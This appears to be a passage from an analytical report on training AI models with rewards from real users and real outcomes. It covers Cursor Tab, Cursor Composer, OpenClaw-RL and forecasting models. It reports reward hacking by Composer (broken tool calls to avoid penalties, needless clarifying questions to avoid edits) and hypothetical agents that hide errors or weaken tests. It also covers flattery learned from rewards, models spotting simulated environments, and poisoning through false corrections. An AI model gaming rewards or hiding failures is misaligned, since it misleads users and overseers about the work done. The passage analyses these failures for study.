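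Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions and cut semantic quality by a quarter. Rewarding semantic quality directly raised it above its original level, but predicted conversions fell to less than half their peak. The policy may have reached part of that peak by exploiting errors in the conversion predictor. The semantic quality score combines false and irrelevant statements, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. Still, the experiment shows that moving the reward closer to a sale does not make the text more truthful, and a developer who wants truthful text may have to reward it separately.

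There is less evidence that other companies train on real transactions. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests searches to shoppers on the online marketplace Taobao. It reports commercial gains from A/B tests, but the model's training reward included predicted clicks, not completed purchases. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales agent rewarded for conversions at the end of a conversation, but a language model played the customers because training on real ones was risky and gave too little feedback. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) uses the outcomes of real sales calls to teach a model when a salesperson should give up. That model never talks to the customer, and it learned by imitating decisions that the researchers had worked out from past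 calls, not by reinforcement learning.

In customer service, the equivalent of a purchase is a resolved query. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% after a switch to Intercom's own model, but does not describe the training reward. VentureBeat describes Intercom's reinforcement learning as "grounded in real resolution outcomes", which could mean that each resolved query earned a reward or that past resolutions were used to train a reward model. Judging the reward also requires knowing what counts as resolved, since a customer who gives up can look much like one who got the right answer.

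## Cursor Tab: accepted and rejected code suggestions

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks it had already collected, whereas the code editor Cursor gets users' reactions within seconds and feeds them straight into training. Its autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the edit as a suggestion, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. Jain and colleagues described how they trained the model on these reactions in September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. SpaceX, which bought the company in August 2026, renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

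A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so Tab also has to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Sometimes no model could predict the code correctly, such as when someone starts a new function in an empty file and could be about to write almost anything.

### Filtering out bad suggestions

One solution is to train a second, smaller model to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. In 2022, Parth Thakkar took apart the editor extension of GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, and described in *copilot internals* what looked like such a model. It was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. An opening bracket before the cursor raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it, presumably because code that ends in a closing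 bracket is more likely to be finished. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not call the language model. Jain and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built a more elaborate filter from 535 programmers' reactions to about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. On past data, it could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. For roughly half of the hidden suggestions, the filter could decide before Copilot generated anything, which would save computing time.

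Cursor's engineers included user acceptance in Tab's reward so that the model would use what it had already learned about code to avoid producing bad suggestions. A filter can hide bad suggestions without training the model to write better ones.

### A reward that teaches silence

In the simplified version that Jain and colleagues published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

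$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by staying silent. More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns $a$ and a rejected one costs $b$, showing it pays when

$$a\,p - b\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose the engineers decided that interruptions were worse than they had thought, and changed the rewards to 0.4 and −0.6. The threshold would rise to 60%. The chances of acceptance in this table are invented:

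| What Tab could suggest | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward with 0.75 and −0.25 | Expected reward with 0.4 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing closing bracket | 90% | +0.65 | +0.30 |
| Renaming a variable that the programmer has just renamed elsewhere | 70% | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| The body of a function with a clear name | 40% | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| The name of a new function | 10% | −0.15 | −0.50 |

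With the first pair of rewards, the model should withhold a suggestion only for the new function's name. With the second, it should also withhold one for the function body.

Jain and colleagues presume that the model develops some internal estimate of whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, but they leave that to the optimiser. The training software never calculates $p$ or compares it with 25%. If ten programmers see a guess at a new function's name and only one accepts, the rewards are −2.25 for the nine rejections and 0.75 for the acceptance. The total is −1.5, so such guesses become rarer. In the basic policy-gradient update, a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the model learns to stay silent only from rejected suggestions. If it stopped making a certain kind of suggestion altogether, it would get no more evidence about whether people wanted that kind.

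Jain and colleagues don't explain why they chose 25% for their example. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the programmer's time:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to read the suggestion} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code by hand} - \text{time to edit it after accepting}}$$

If there is no wait, reading a suggestion takes 2 seconds, tidying it up after accepting it takes 2 and writing the code by hand takes 10, the threshold is 2/(10 − 2), or 25%. In practice, Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict reading time from Copilot's logs, let alone the other quantities. Programmers also disagree about how often they want suggestions. Cognition, which makes a rival editor, reports in its announcement *Windsurf Tab v2* that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others found the same model not bold enough. The company now lets each user choose a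 level of aggressiveness.

### A new version every two hours

A single keypress is weak evidence because individual rewards vary much more than the average reward they are used to estimate. If programmers accept some kind of suggestion 30% of the time, its expected reward is only 0.05, while each individual reward is either 0.75 or −0.25. It would take about 340 such suggestions for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Cursor has enough traffic to collect samples of that size. At 400 million requests a day, it receives 25 to 33 million in one and a half to two hours, although many of them lead to no suggestion. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows it to train on editor actions only from users who have turned off Privacy Mode.

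Cursor can't keep training on the same log, because the method needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current model. Suppose Tab often suggests a print statement after a loop, and programmers usually reject it. After an update, Tab suggests the print statement less often and a comment more often. The old log is full of rejected print statements. Training on it again would suppress them further, perhaps even where people want them, and would teach the model almost nothing about how people react to the comments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a later post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues about Cursor's coding agent, warns that stale data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

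In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect user reactions for the next one. Repeating this process continuously would allow 12 to 16 updates a day, whereas most developers release a new model every few months. An inspector who copied the model in the morning could have a copy several versions out of date by evening.

Training on live users also limits the choice of algorithm. A unit test can grade many answers to the same prompt, but a programmer normally reacts to one suggestion, and then the code changes. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software, explains that this rules out GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. The RLinf team used a simplified form of PPO instead. The team also had to define a rejection, so it modified a code-completion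 plugin to report one if the user made another edit or did not press Tab within 10 seconds, which is a very short attribution window. Jain and colleagues don't give Cursor's own definition.

RLinf did not have enough real users to train on, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The model learned to make suggestions that DeepSeek scores higher, but the result doesn't show whether programmers would have pressed Tab more often.

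### About 1% more accepted suggestions

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

Allowing for rounding, the increase was somewhere between 0.1% and 2.2%, assuming that people used the editor as much as before. The main benefit was fewer interruptions. Jain and colleagues don't give the original accept rate, but if it was 30%, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would compare with the new model's output as follows:

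| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

If a filter had hidden 210 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, and programmers would have rejected all 210, the accept rate would have risen by 26.6%, nearly as much as it did with the new model. Real filters also hide some suggestions that people want, so Tab probably learned to write some better suggestions as well as to withhold bad ones. But Jain and colleagues don't describe an A/B test or say whether anything else about the model changed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from live training.

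GitHub got a similar result without training on live keypresses. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions* describes a model whose reward came from a large reasoning model with written criteria for a good edit. In an A/B test, the November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version it replaced and had a 26.5% higher accept rate, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. Users' reactions still affected which model GitHub released, because it had tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer before one did well enough in A/B testing.

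### What an accepted suggestion leaves out

A code completion tool can raise its accept rate by suggesting only obvious code. Cognition warns of a model so cautious that it makes a suggestion only once an hour, so it kept the frequency of suggestions constant when it compared versions. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested filters that hide some suggestions in JetBrains editors. The accept rate rose by 33 to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10 to 14%. The fall was not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, but it would be expected if the filters also hid some useful suggestions.

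Another weakness of Cursor's simplified reward is that it favours short suggestions. Suppose the model can write three lines of code, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if all of it is right. Shown together, the three lines have a 51% chance of acceptance and an expected reward of 0.26. Shown one at a time, they have an expected reward of 0.55 each, or 1.65 in total, even though the code is the same and the programmer is interrupted two more times. Jain and colleagues write that the reward they actually use accounts for the size of a suggestion, but they don't publish the formula.

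Mozannar and colleagues found evidence of this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then gave it correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already contained the first lines of the solution, the model often rated a very short continuation most likely to be accepted. In at least 40 problems, the top-rated continuation was a single token. This may partly reflect the suggestions Copilot had shown people, since they trained the model only on those.

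GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised for acceptance and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to count how many accepted characters programmers kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

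Programmers delete much of the code they accept. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) found that developers abandoned 31% of 5,831 accepted suggestions from another coding assistant within 15 minutes. The team looked for suggestions that people had later edited, so the share may be lower among accepted suggestions in general. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reports that in short laboratory tasks, programmers discarded 62% of the code suggestions they accepted and left only 14% intact.

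Under Cursor's published reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 even if the programmer deletes it a minute later. If deleted suggestions earned −0.25 instead, and programmers kept 69% of what they accepted, the expected reward would be $0.69\,p - 0.25$ and the threshold for showing a suggestion would rise from 25% to about 36%. Checking whether accepted code remains is feasible, since Thakkar found that Copilot's extension did so at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after insertion. The extension counted the code as still there if less than about half of it had changed. Even a 15-minute wait would fit within Cursor's loop.

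Programmers may keep code that is wrong, and the published reward doesn't involve running it. De Moor and colleagues note that programmers often accept a suggestion before checking it. A bug that looks plausible earns as much reward as a correct line, and may earn more if the correct line looks odd. Rejections are also unreliable, because a programmer may use the idea but type their own version, or may be looking at something else. In a study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from the logs, and with 84% when they also knew what the programmer had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation.

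### One suggestion, one keypress

Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning on the behaviour of huge numbers of people and produces a new version every two hours, but in the published example Tab doesn't act as an agent. Each episode consists of one suggestion and one reaction. The model runs no commands, and the programmer decides whether each edit goes into the file. The reward doesn't depend on what happens next, so training doesn't reward the model for making a poor suggestion now to set up a better one later.

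The full reward also accounts for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there. If it adds up the rewards from several jumps, an episode might last for a handful of keypresses. Readers would need the full formula to know how many actions each reward covers, because they can't infer this from the frequency of updates or the number of users.

Tab has also become less important to the company. *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) reports that Cursor had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, but twice as many agent users as Tab users by February 2026. A month later, Jackson and colleagues reported using a similar training loop for the agent.

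## Cursor Composer and OpenClaw-RL: agents trained on what happens after they act

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Given a request such as "fix the login error", it reads files, searches the codebase, runs commands and edits code. A request can take dozens of actions, and the user reacts to their combined result. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on these reactions, a method the company calls real-time RL.

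Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but that the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

### From a coding session to an update

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The editor logs what users do after Composer acts.
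2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training software uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

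The whole process takes about five hours. The batches have to be large because the rewards are noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies some of Cursor's infrastructure, explains why simulation has an advantage here in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and training can compare the results. A real user sees only one attempt, as with Tab. If they are happy with it, the training software can't tell whether the agent did well or the task was easy.

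Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and they don't explain whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would leave 6.9%. The first two measures are also obvious candidates for the training reward. If Cursor trained on them, the result is weaker evidence that the code improved, as with OpenAI's A/B tests, which counted thumbs ratings.

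### How much of Composer comes from live training

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions to reward correct, concise code and good communication. The report's account of reinforcement learning does not include training on live users.

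Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, confirmed in the Sequoia Capital interview that Cursor does this as well. He said the company finds signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output and uses them to update the model every few hours. He declined to describe the reward signal in Composer's reinforcement learning when the interviewer asked about it. Someone who read only the technical report could get a detailed picture of Composer's training that leaves out one of its sources of reward.

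Live training probably plays a fairly small part. Cassano said it can't create a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad agent long enough to give feedback. Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulated training, and live training then improves a model that is already good. Failures also do more harm with real users, since a bad attempt in a simulation wastes only computing time.

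### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages it sends to the editor to open a file or run a command. A call that is malformed or names a nonexistent tool does nothing useful. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, which probably looked like routine data cleaning.

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure −1 (Cursor's real values are secret). An honest attempt with a probability $p$ of success has an expected reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$:

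| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

With the filter in place, the model did better on average by making a broken call than an honest attempt whenever its chance of success was below 50%. The discarded examples never reinforced broken calls directly, because they produced no updates. But each failed attempt made similar attempts less likely, and the lost probability had to go to other outputs. Broken calls could gain some of that probability, and they were never penalized.

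The reward formula in this example is sensible, since it gives +1 for success and −1 for failure. The fault is in the data filter. If $k$ is 1 for examples that the filter keeps and 0 for those it discards, the model is really trained on

$$R_{\text{effective}} = k \times R$$

An engineer who checked only the code for $R$ would have found nothing wrong. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Any genuine attempt with some chance of success then has a higher expected reward than a broken call (last column).

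### Questions instead of edits

The other hack did involve the reward function. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

Some of these questions are useful. If a user asks Composer to "clean up the database code", asking what they mean is better than rewriting 40 files. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

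They don't explain the quirk, but a common training method could produce one like it. Suppose Composer faces equal numbers of edits with a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of success, and training compares each edit with the average edit. If that comparison leaves out responses without an edit, asking a question counts as average. The average chance of success is 60%, so asking a question beats making the 50% and 30% edits. Once Composer stops making those, the average rises to 80%, and asking a question beats making the 70% edits too.

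Asking too many questions can even improve a metric like the one in Cursor's A/B test. For example, an agent might get 800 easy requests, where 90% of edits remain in the codebase, and 200 risky ones, where 50% do. If it edits every time, 820 of its 1,000 edits last, or 82%. If it asks a question in half of the risky cases and the user gives up, 770 of its 900 edits last, or 85.6%, although users get less done. Nothing indicates that this produced the reported gain of 2.28%, but reporting the total number of edits as well would help to rule it out.

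Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for asking. In the +1 and −1 example, a question with a reward of −0.4 is better than an edit only if the edit's chance of success is below 30%. A fixed penalty is crude because it applies equally to necessary and needless questions. Cursor also has to guard against unwanted edits, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test of whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question about it. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) says that users differ in how much they want an agent to ask or push back.

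### Do live users deter cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get things done will object, which makes each attempted hack a kind of bug report.

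This is true of some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which an AI agent deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. When a real user asks for a new feature, there is usually no hidden answer on the computer. Live training also avoids a problem Cassano described, in which models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

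Cursor's two examples are less reassuring, however, because both hacks arose during live training. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but the filter discarded those examples, so the annoyance had no effect on training. Engineers discovered the fall in editing themselves rather than through user complaints. User dissatisfaction can correct a hack only if the system records it, counts it against the behaviour that caused it and gives it enough weight.

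The argument also assumes that users can see the fault. Suppose a program crashes, and Composer can either repair the cause or hide the error message. The repair works 70% of the time, and users complain whenever it fails. Hiding the message never repairs anything, but only 10% of users notice before the reward is recorded. With +1 for no complaint and −1 for a complaint, the expected rewards are

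$$0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4 \quad\text{for the repair, and}\quad 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 \quad\text{for hiding the message}$$

In this case, impatient and demanding users make the problem worse, because they punish the failures they notice and the agent learns to fail in ways they don't. An edit that leaves a security hole can stay in the codebase for months. Cursor's tests before each release may catch some of the faults that users miss.

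A programmer may prefer an agent that praises a poor design and builds it without argument, just as ChatGPT's users preferred the flattering update in A/B tests. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Even if it does, what users want today may differ from what they will want when they have to maintain the code. Live users are therefore a useful check only on failures they notice quickly and dislike, though many coding failures are of this kind.

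### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

In March 2026, most interactions with Composer were short enough for it to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users would judge finished work instead of a single edit, and they were adapting the training loop to this change.

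If users react once every eight hours instead of once an hour, Cursor needs eight times as many users, or eight times as long, to collect the same number of rewards. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company was shortening the update cycle for the time being but would eventually have to lengthen it again. He also pointed to the problem of credit assignment, because a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a long session doesn't show which steps were good or bad.

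The change also affects what the model learns from the reward. A reaction to one edit mostly rewards that edit. If the reward depends on a finished feature after 300 actions, training can favour an early step that looks unhelpful, such as writing a test that fails, because it leads to a better result. Composer already gets some training of this kind in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes sessions so long that the model has to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

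For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints that target one step at a time. For example, a single call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of calls, barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model to act without the reminder as it would with it. Cursor's post on Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live training. Robinson describes a less direct use of feedback, in which users' ratings, comments and A/B results help Cursor design evaluations and harder training tasks.

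After buying Cursor in August 2026, SpaceX merged the two companies' product and model teams, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The renamed product, Grok Build, still offers models from several developers. Its agents can divide up tasks, message one another and keep working in the cloud after the user closes the terminal, so it increasingly supports the long, unsupervised work that Jackson and colleagues expected. When Cursor announced the sale, it called Grok 4.6 an early example of what the companies could build together, but did not mention rewards from users. It is therefore unclear whether the five-hour loop is still in use, or whether it now trains Grok models too.

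The merger also raises the question of who receives the logs. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched the personal agent Grok Bot in August.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning from the next message

Cursor's reward code is secret, but *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar, open-source framework for training agents while people use them. OpenClaw is a popular open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Researchers at Princeton developed the framework independently of the OpenClaw team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

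Whenever an agent acts, something follows: the user replies, a tool returns a result, or the screen changes. Wang and colleagues call this the next state and use it to judge the action before it. Four components run at the same time, so that none has to wait for the others:

- The environment is the user's device or, for large-scale training, a set of computers in the cloud.
- The policy server runs the current model and answers requests.
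- The judge is a language model that scores each action after seeing what followed.
- The trainer updates the weights and sends them to the policy server.

The judge gives each action +1, −1 or 0, and can vote several times and take the majority. For the personal agent, its instructions assign +1 when the user says thanks or moves on to the next task, or when a tool returns a result without an error. They assign −1 for an error or a request to redo, rephrase or change something, and 0 for an ambiguous reaction. An inspector with a saved log and a copy of the judge could rerun the scoring, though randomness in the votes could change some scores.

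One training method uses this score as the reward. The other uses corrections, which contain more information than a single number. If a user writes, "You should have checked the file first," the judge turns this into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how it changes the model's probabilities for each token $v$:

$$\Delta_v = \log \pi(v \mid \text{prompt and hint}) - \log \pi(v \mid \text{prompt})$$

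Suppose that without the hint, the model has a 60% chance of starting by editing the file and a 20% chance of starting by reading it. With the hint, the chance of editing falls to 10% and the chance of reading rises to 80%. Treating each choice as one token, $\Delta$ is −1.79 for editing and +1.39 for reading. Training then makes editing less likely and reading more likely, even without the hint. The software limits each difference (to between −1 and +1 for the personal agent) so that one strange hint doesn't change the model too much. It also writes three hints and picks the one that changes the model's most likely words the least.

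### About ten sessions to learn a preference

To test the personal agent, Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and three simulated users who worked with it on school mathematics. A student disliked answers that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users did not reveal these preferences in their first message. The team counted the sessions needed before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row:

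| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (saves notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (saves notes, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the methods clearly helped. But when each user had their own model, which is what "personal agent" suggests, training was hardly faster than saving notes about the user and showing them to an unchanged model. Notes are also easier to read, correct and delete than a change to the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that training, unlike notes, doesn't make every prompt longer.

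The preferences were easy to measure, and the agent learned to do what the measure rewarded. Before training, one of its comments to a student gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with emoji, including "Brilliant work!" This counts as a success because the simulated teacher had asked for warmth, but a user who wanted flattery about a business plan could train the agent in the same way.

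The framework also trains agents for terminals, graphical interfaces, software repairs and tool use. In two of these settings, the team compared a reward for the final result alone with one that added the judge's score for each step. With the added scores, accuracy on a mathematics competition with tools rose from 19% to 25%, or about two more problems out of 30. Accuracy on tasks in graphical interfaces rose from 31% to 33%, but the team measured this on the tasks used for training, so the gain shows little about performance on new ones. The Decoder reported that the paper's first version had a much larger gain in tool use, from 17% to 30%.

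### When a command succeeds but the action was wrong

The state of a computer after an action can be better evidence than a user's mood. A program can check whether a file exists or a test passes, and can rerun the action if someone saved a full copy of the system beforehand. But an agent with access to the system can often change the evidence itself. For example, a coding agent can make a test pass by weakening the test instead of repairing the program.

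The judge's instructions for the personal agent leave a larger gap because they treat a successful tool result as a sign that the action worked. Suppose a user asks for more disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of family photos. The command finishes without an error, so the judge is supposed to give it +1. If the user complains ten messages later, the deletion keeps its positive reward, because the −1 applies only to the agent's last action before the complaint.

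For the other agents, adding the final result to each step's score reduces this problem. If success counts as 1, a helpful step in a successful run gets 2 and an unhelpful one gets 0. This also makes the training more agentic, because the reward for each action depends partly on how the whole task ends. The personal agent uses the same framework and can take equally long series of actions, but it isn't rewarded for the outcome of the series.

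Wang and colleagues warn that malicious users could poison a model with misleading corrections, and that a personal model may store private information in its weights. Poisoning would be far easier with OpenClaw-RL than at Cursor, which uses billions of tokens for each update. In the personal-agent experiment, 16 samples triggered an update, so one user could supply the whole batch and change the model for everyone sharing it.

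## Forecasts: rewards from events the model does not cause

A malicious user can change what OpenClaw-RL learns by typing false corrections. Someone who wanted to do the same to a model that learns from election results would have to change the election or the record of who won. The model also can't use flattery to raise its reward, because the voters never see its forecast.

### Hiding the future

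Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs avoided waiting weeks for each reward by using past events and hiding their outcomes from the model. They froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generated a yes-or-no question whose answer became clear only later. The model read material from before that date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability, which the software scored against the outcome. All the events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't answer from memory.

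Information from the future can leak in even if every article has the right date. Suppose a developer in June collects questions that already have an answer, and one of them is whether a minister will resign before December. That question can have an answer by June only if the minister has resigned, so a model could learn to say yes whenever the deadline is far off. An earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), kept such questions out of its test set and trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes themselves.

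### Two scores that reward honesty

Write $p$ for the model's probability and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two usual scores are

$$\text{log score} = y \ln p + (1-y) \ln (1-p), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

A higher log score is better. A lower Brier score is better, so developers train on its negative, or on 1 minus the score.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. The table gives the average result of four possible answers. The last column is a simpler rule, which pays the model whatever probability it gave to the outcome that occurred:

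| Reported probability | Log score | Brier score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | −0.93 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A model gets its best expected log or Brier score by reporting its actual probability estimate. The simple rule might look just as reasonable to someone skimming the code, but it rewards the model most for claiming to be certain.

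For the Brier score, the reason is visible in the average. If the true chance is $q$, the average score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, and the second comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the true probability is the only answer that does best on average. The true probability can still score badly on a single question, so training needs many questions. For example, a model that correctly says 70% gets a log score of −1.20 in the three cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen.

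### From 0.247 to 0.179

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions, with the log score as the reward. The model answered each question four times, and training favoured the answers that scored above their average. The team tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. If events it gives an 80% probability happen 60% of the time, the gap for those events is 0.2.

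| | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven answers | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The improvement is large, but the untrained model forecast very poorly. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, and the untrained model was barely better than that on Brier score and worse on log score. Much of the problem was misplaced confidence. An average gap of 0.218 adds at least about $0.218^2 \approx 0.05$ to the Brier score, so correcting the probabilities could have lowered it from 0.247 to about 0.20 without the model learning anything new about the world. The rest of the gain probably reflects better judgement about which events would happen.

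### Who decides what happened

Software also determined the outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that could read later news but never saw the forecasts, resolved the questions. The team discarded questions that Gemini could not settle with high confidence, and describes Gemini's remaining mistakes as noise. The team is right that the trained model can't exploit those mistakes the way an agent might win over a judge that reads its messages.

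The mistakes don't simply average out, though. A proper score teaches the model the probability that the resolver will record a yes. If the resolver gets a share $e$ of outcomes wrong at random, the best answer is no longer $q$ but

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 99% chance is 94%, so the model learns to be too cautious about near-certainties. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction do more damage. If the resolver takes a lack of news to mean that nothing happened, and so misses one real event in ten, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 70% chance is 63%. The news collection was in English, and if most of the missed events were in countries that the English-language press rarely covers, the model would learn that less happens there. Lightning Rod Labs' own test of 500 questions used the same procedure and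 would contain the same error.

An inspector could measure the problem by looking up a few hundred outcomes. The inspector can also use those outcomes to score forecasts the model never made, just as a unit test can check code the model never wrote.

### Forecasting agents

The model in *Future-as-Label* worked from information that somebody else had prepared. Two papers from October 2026 train models to find their own evidence.

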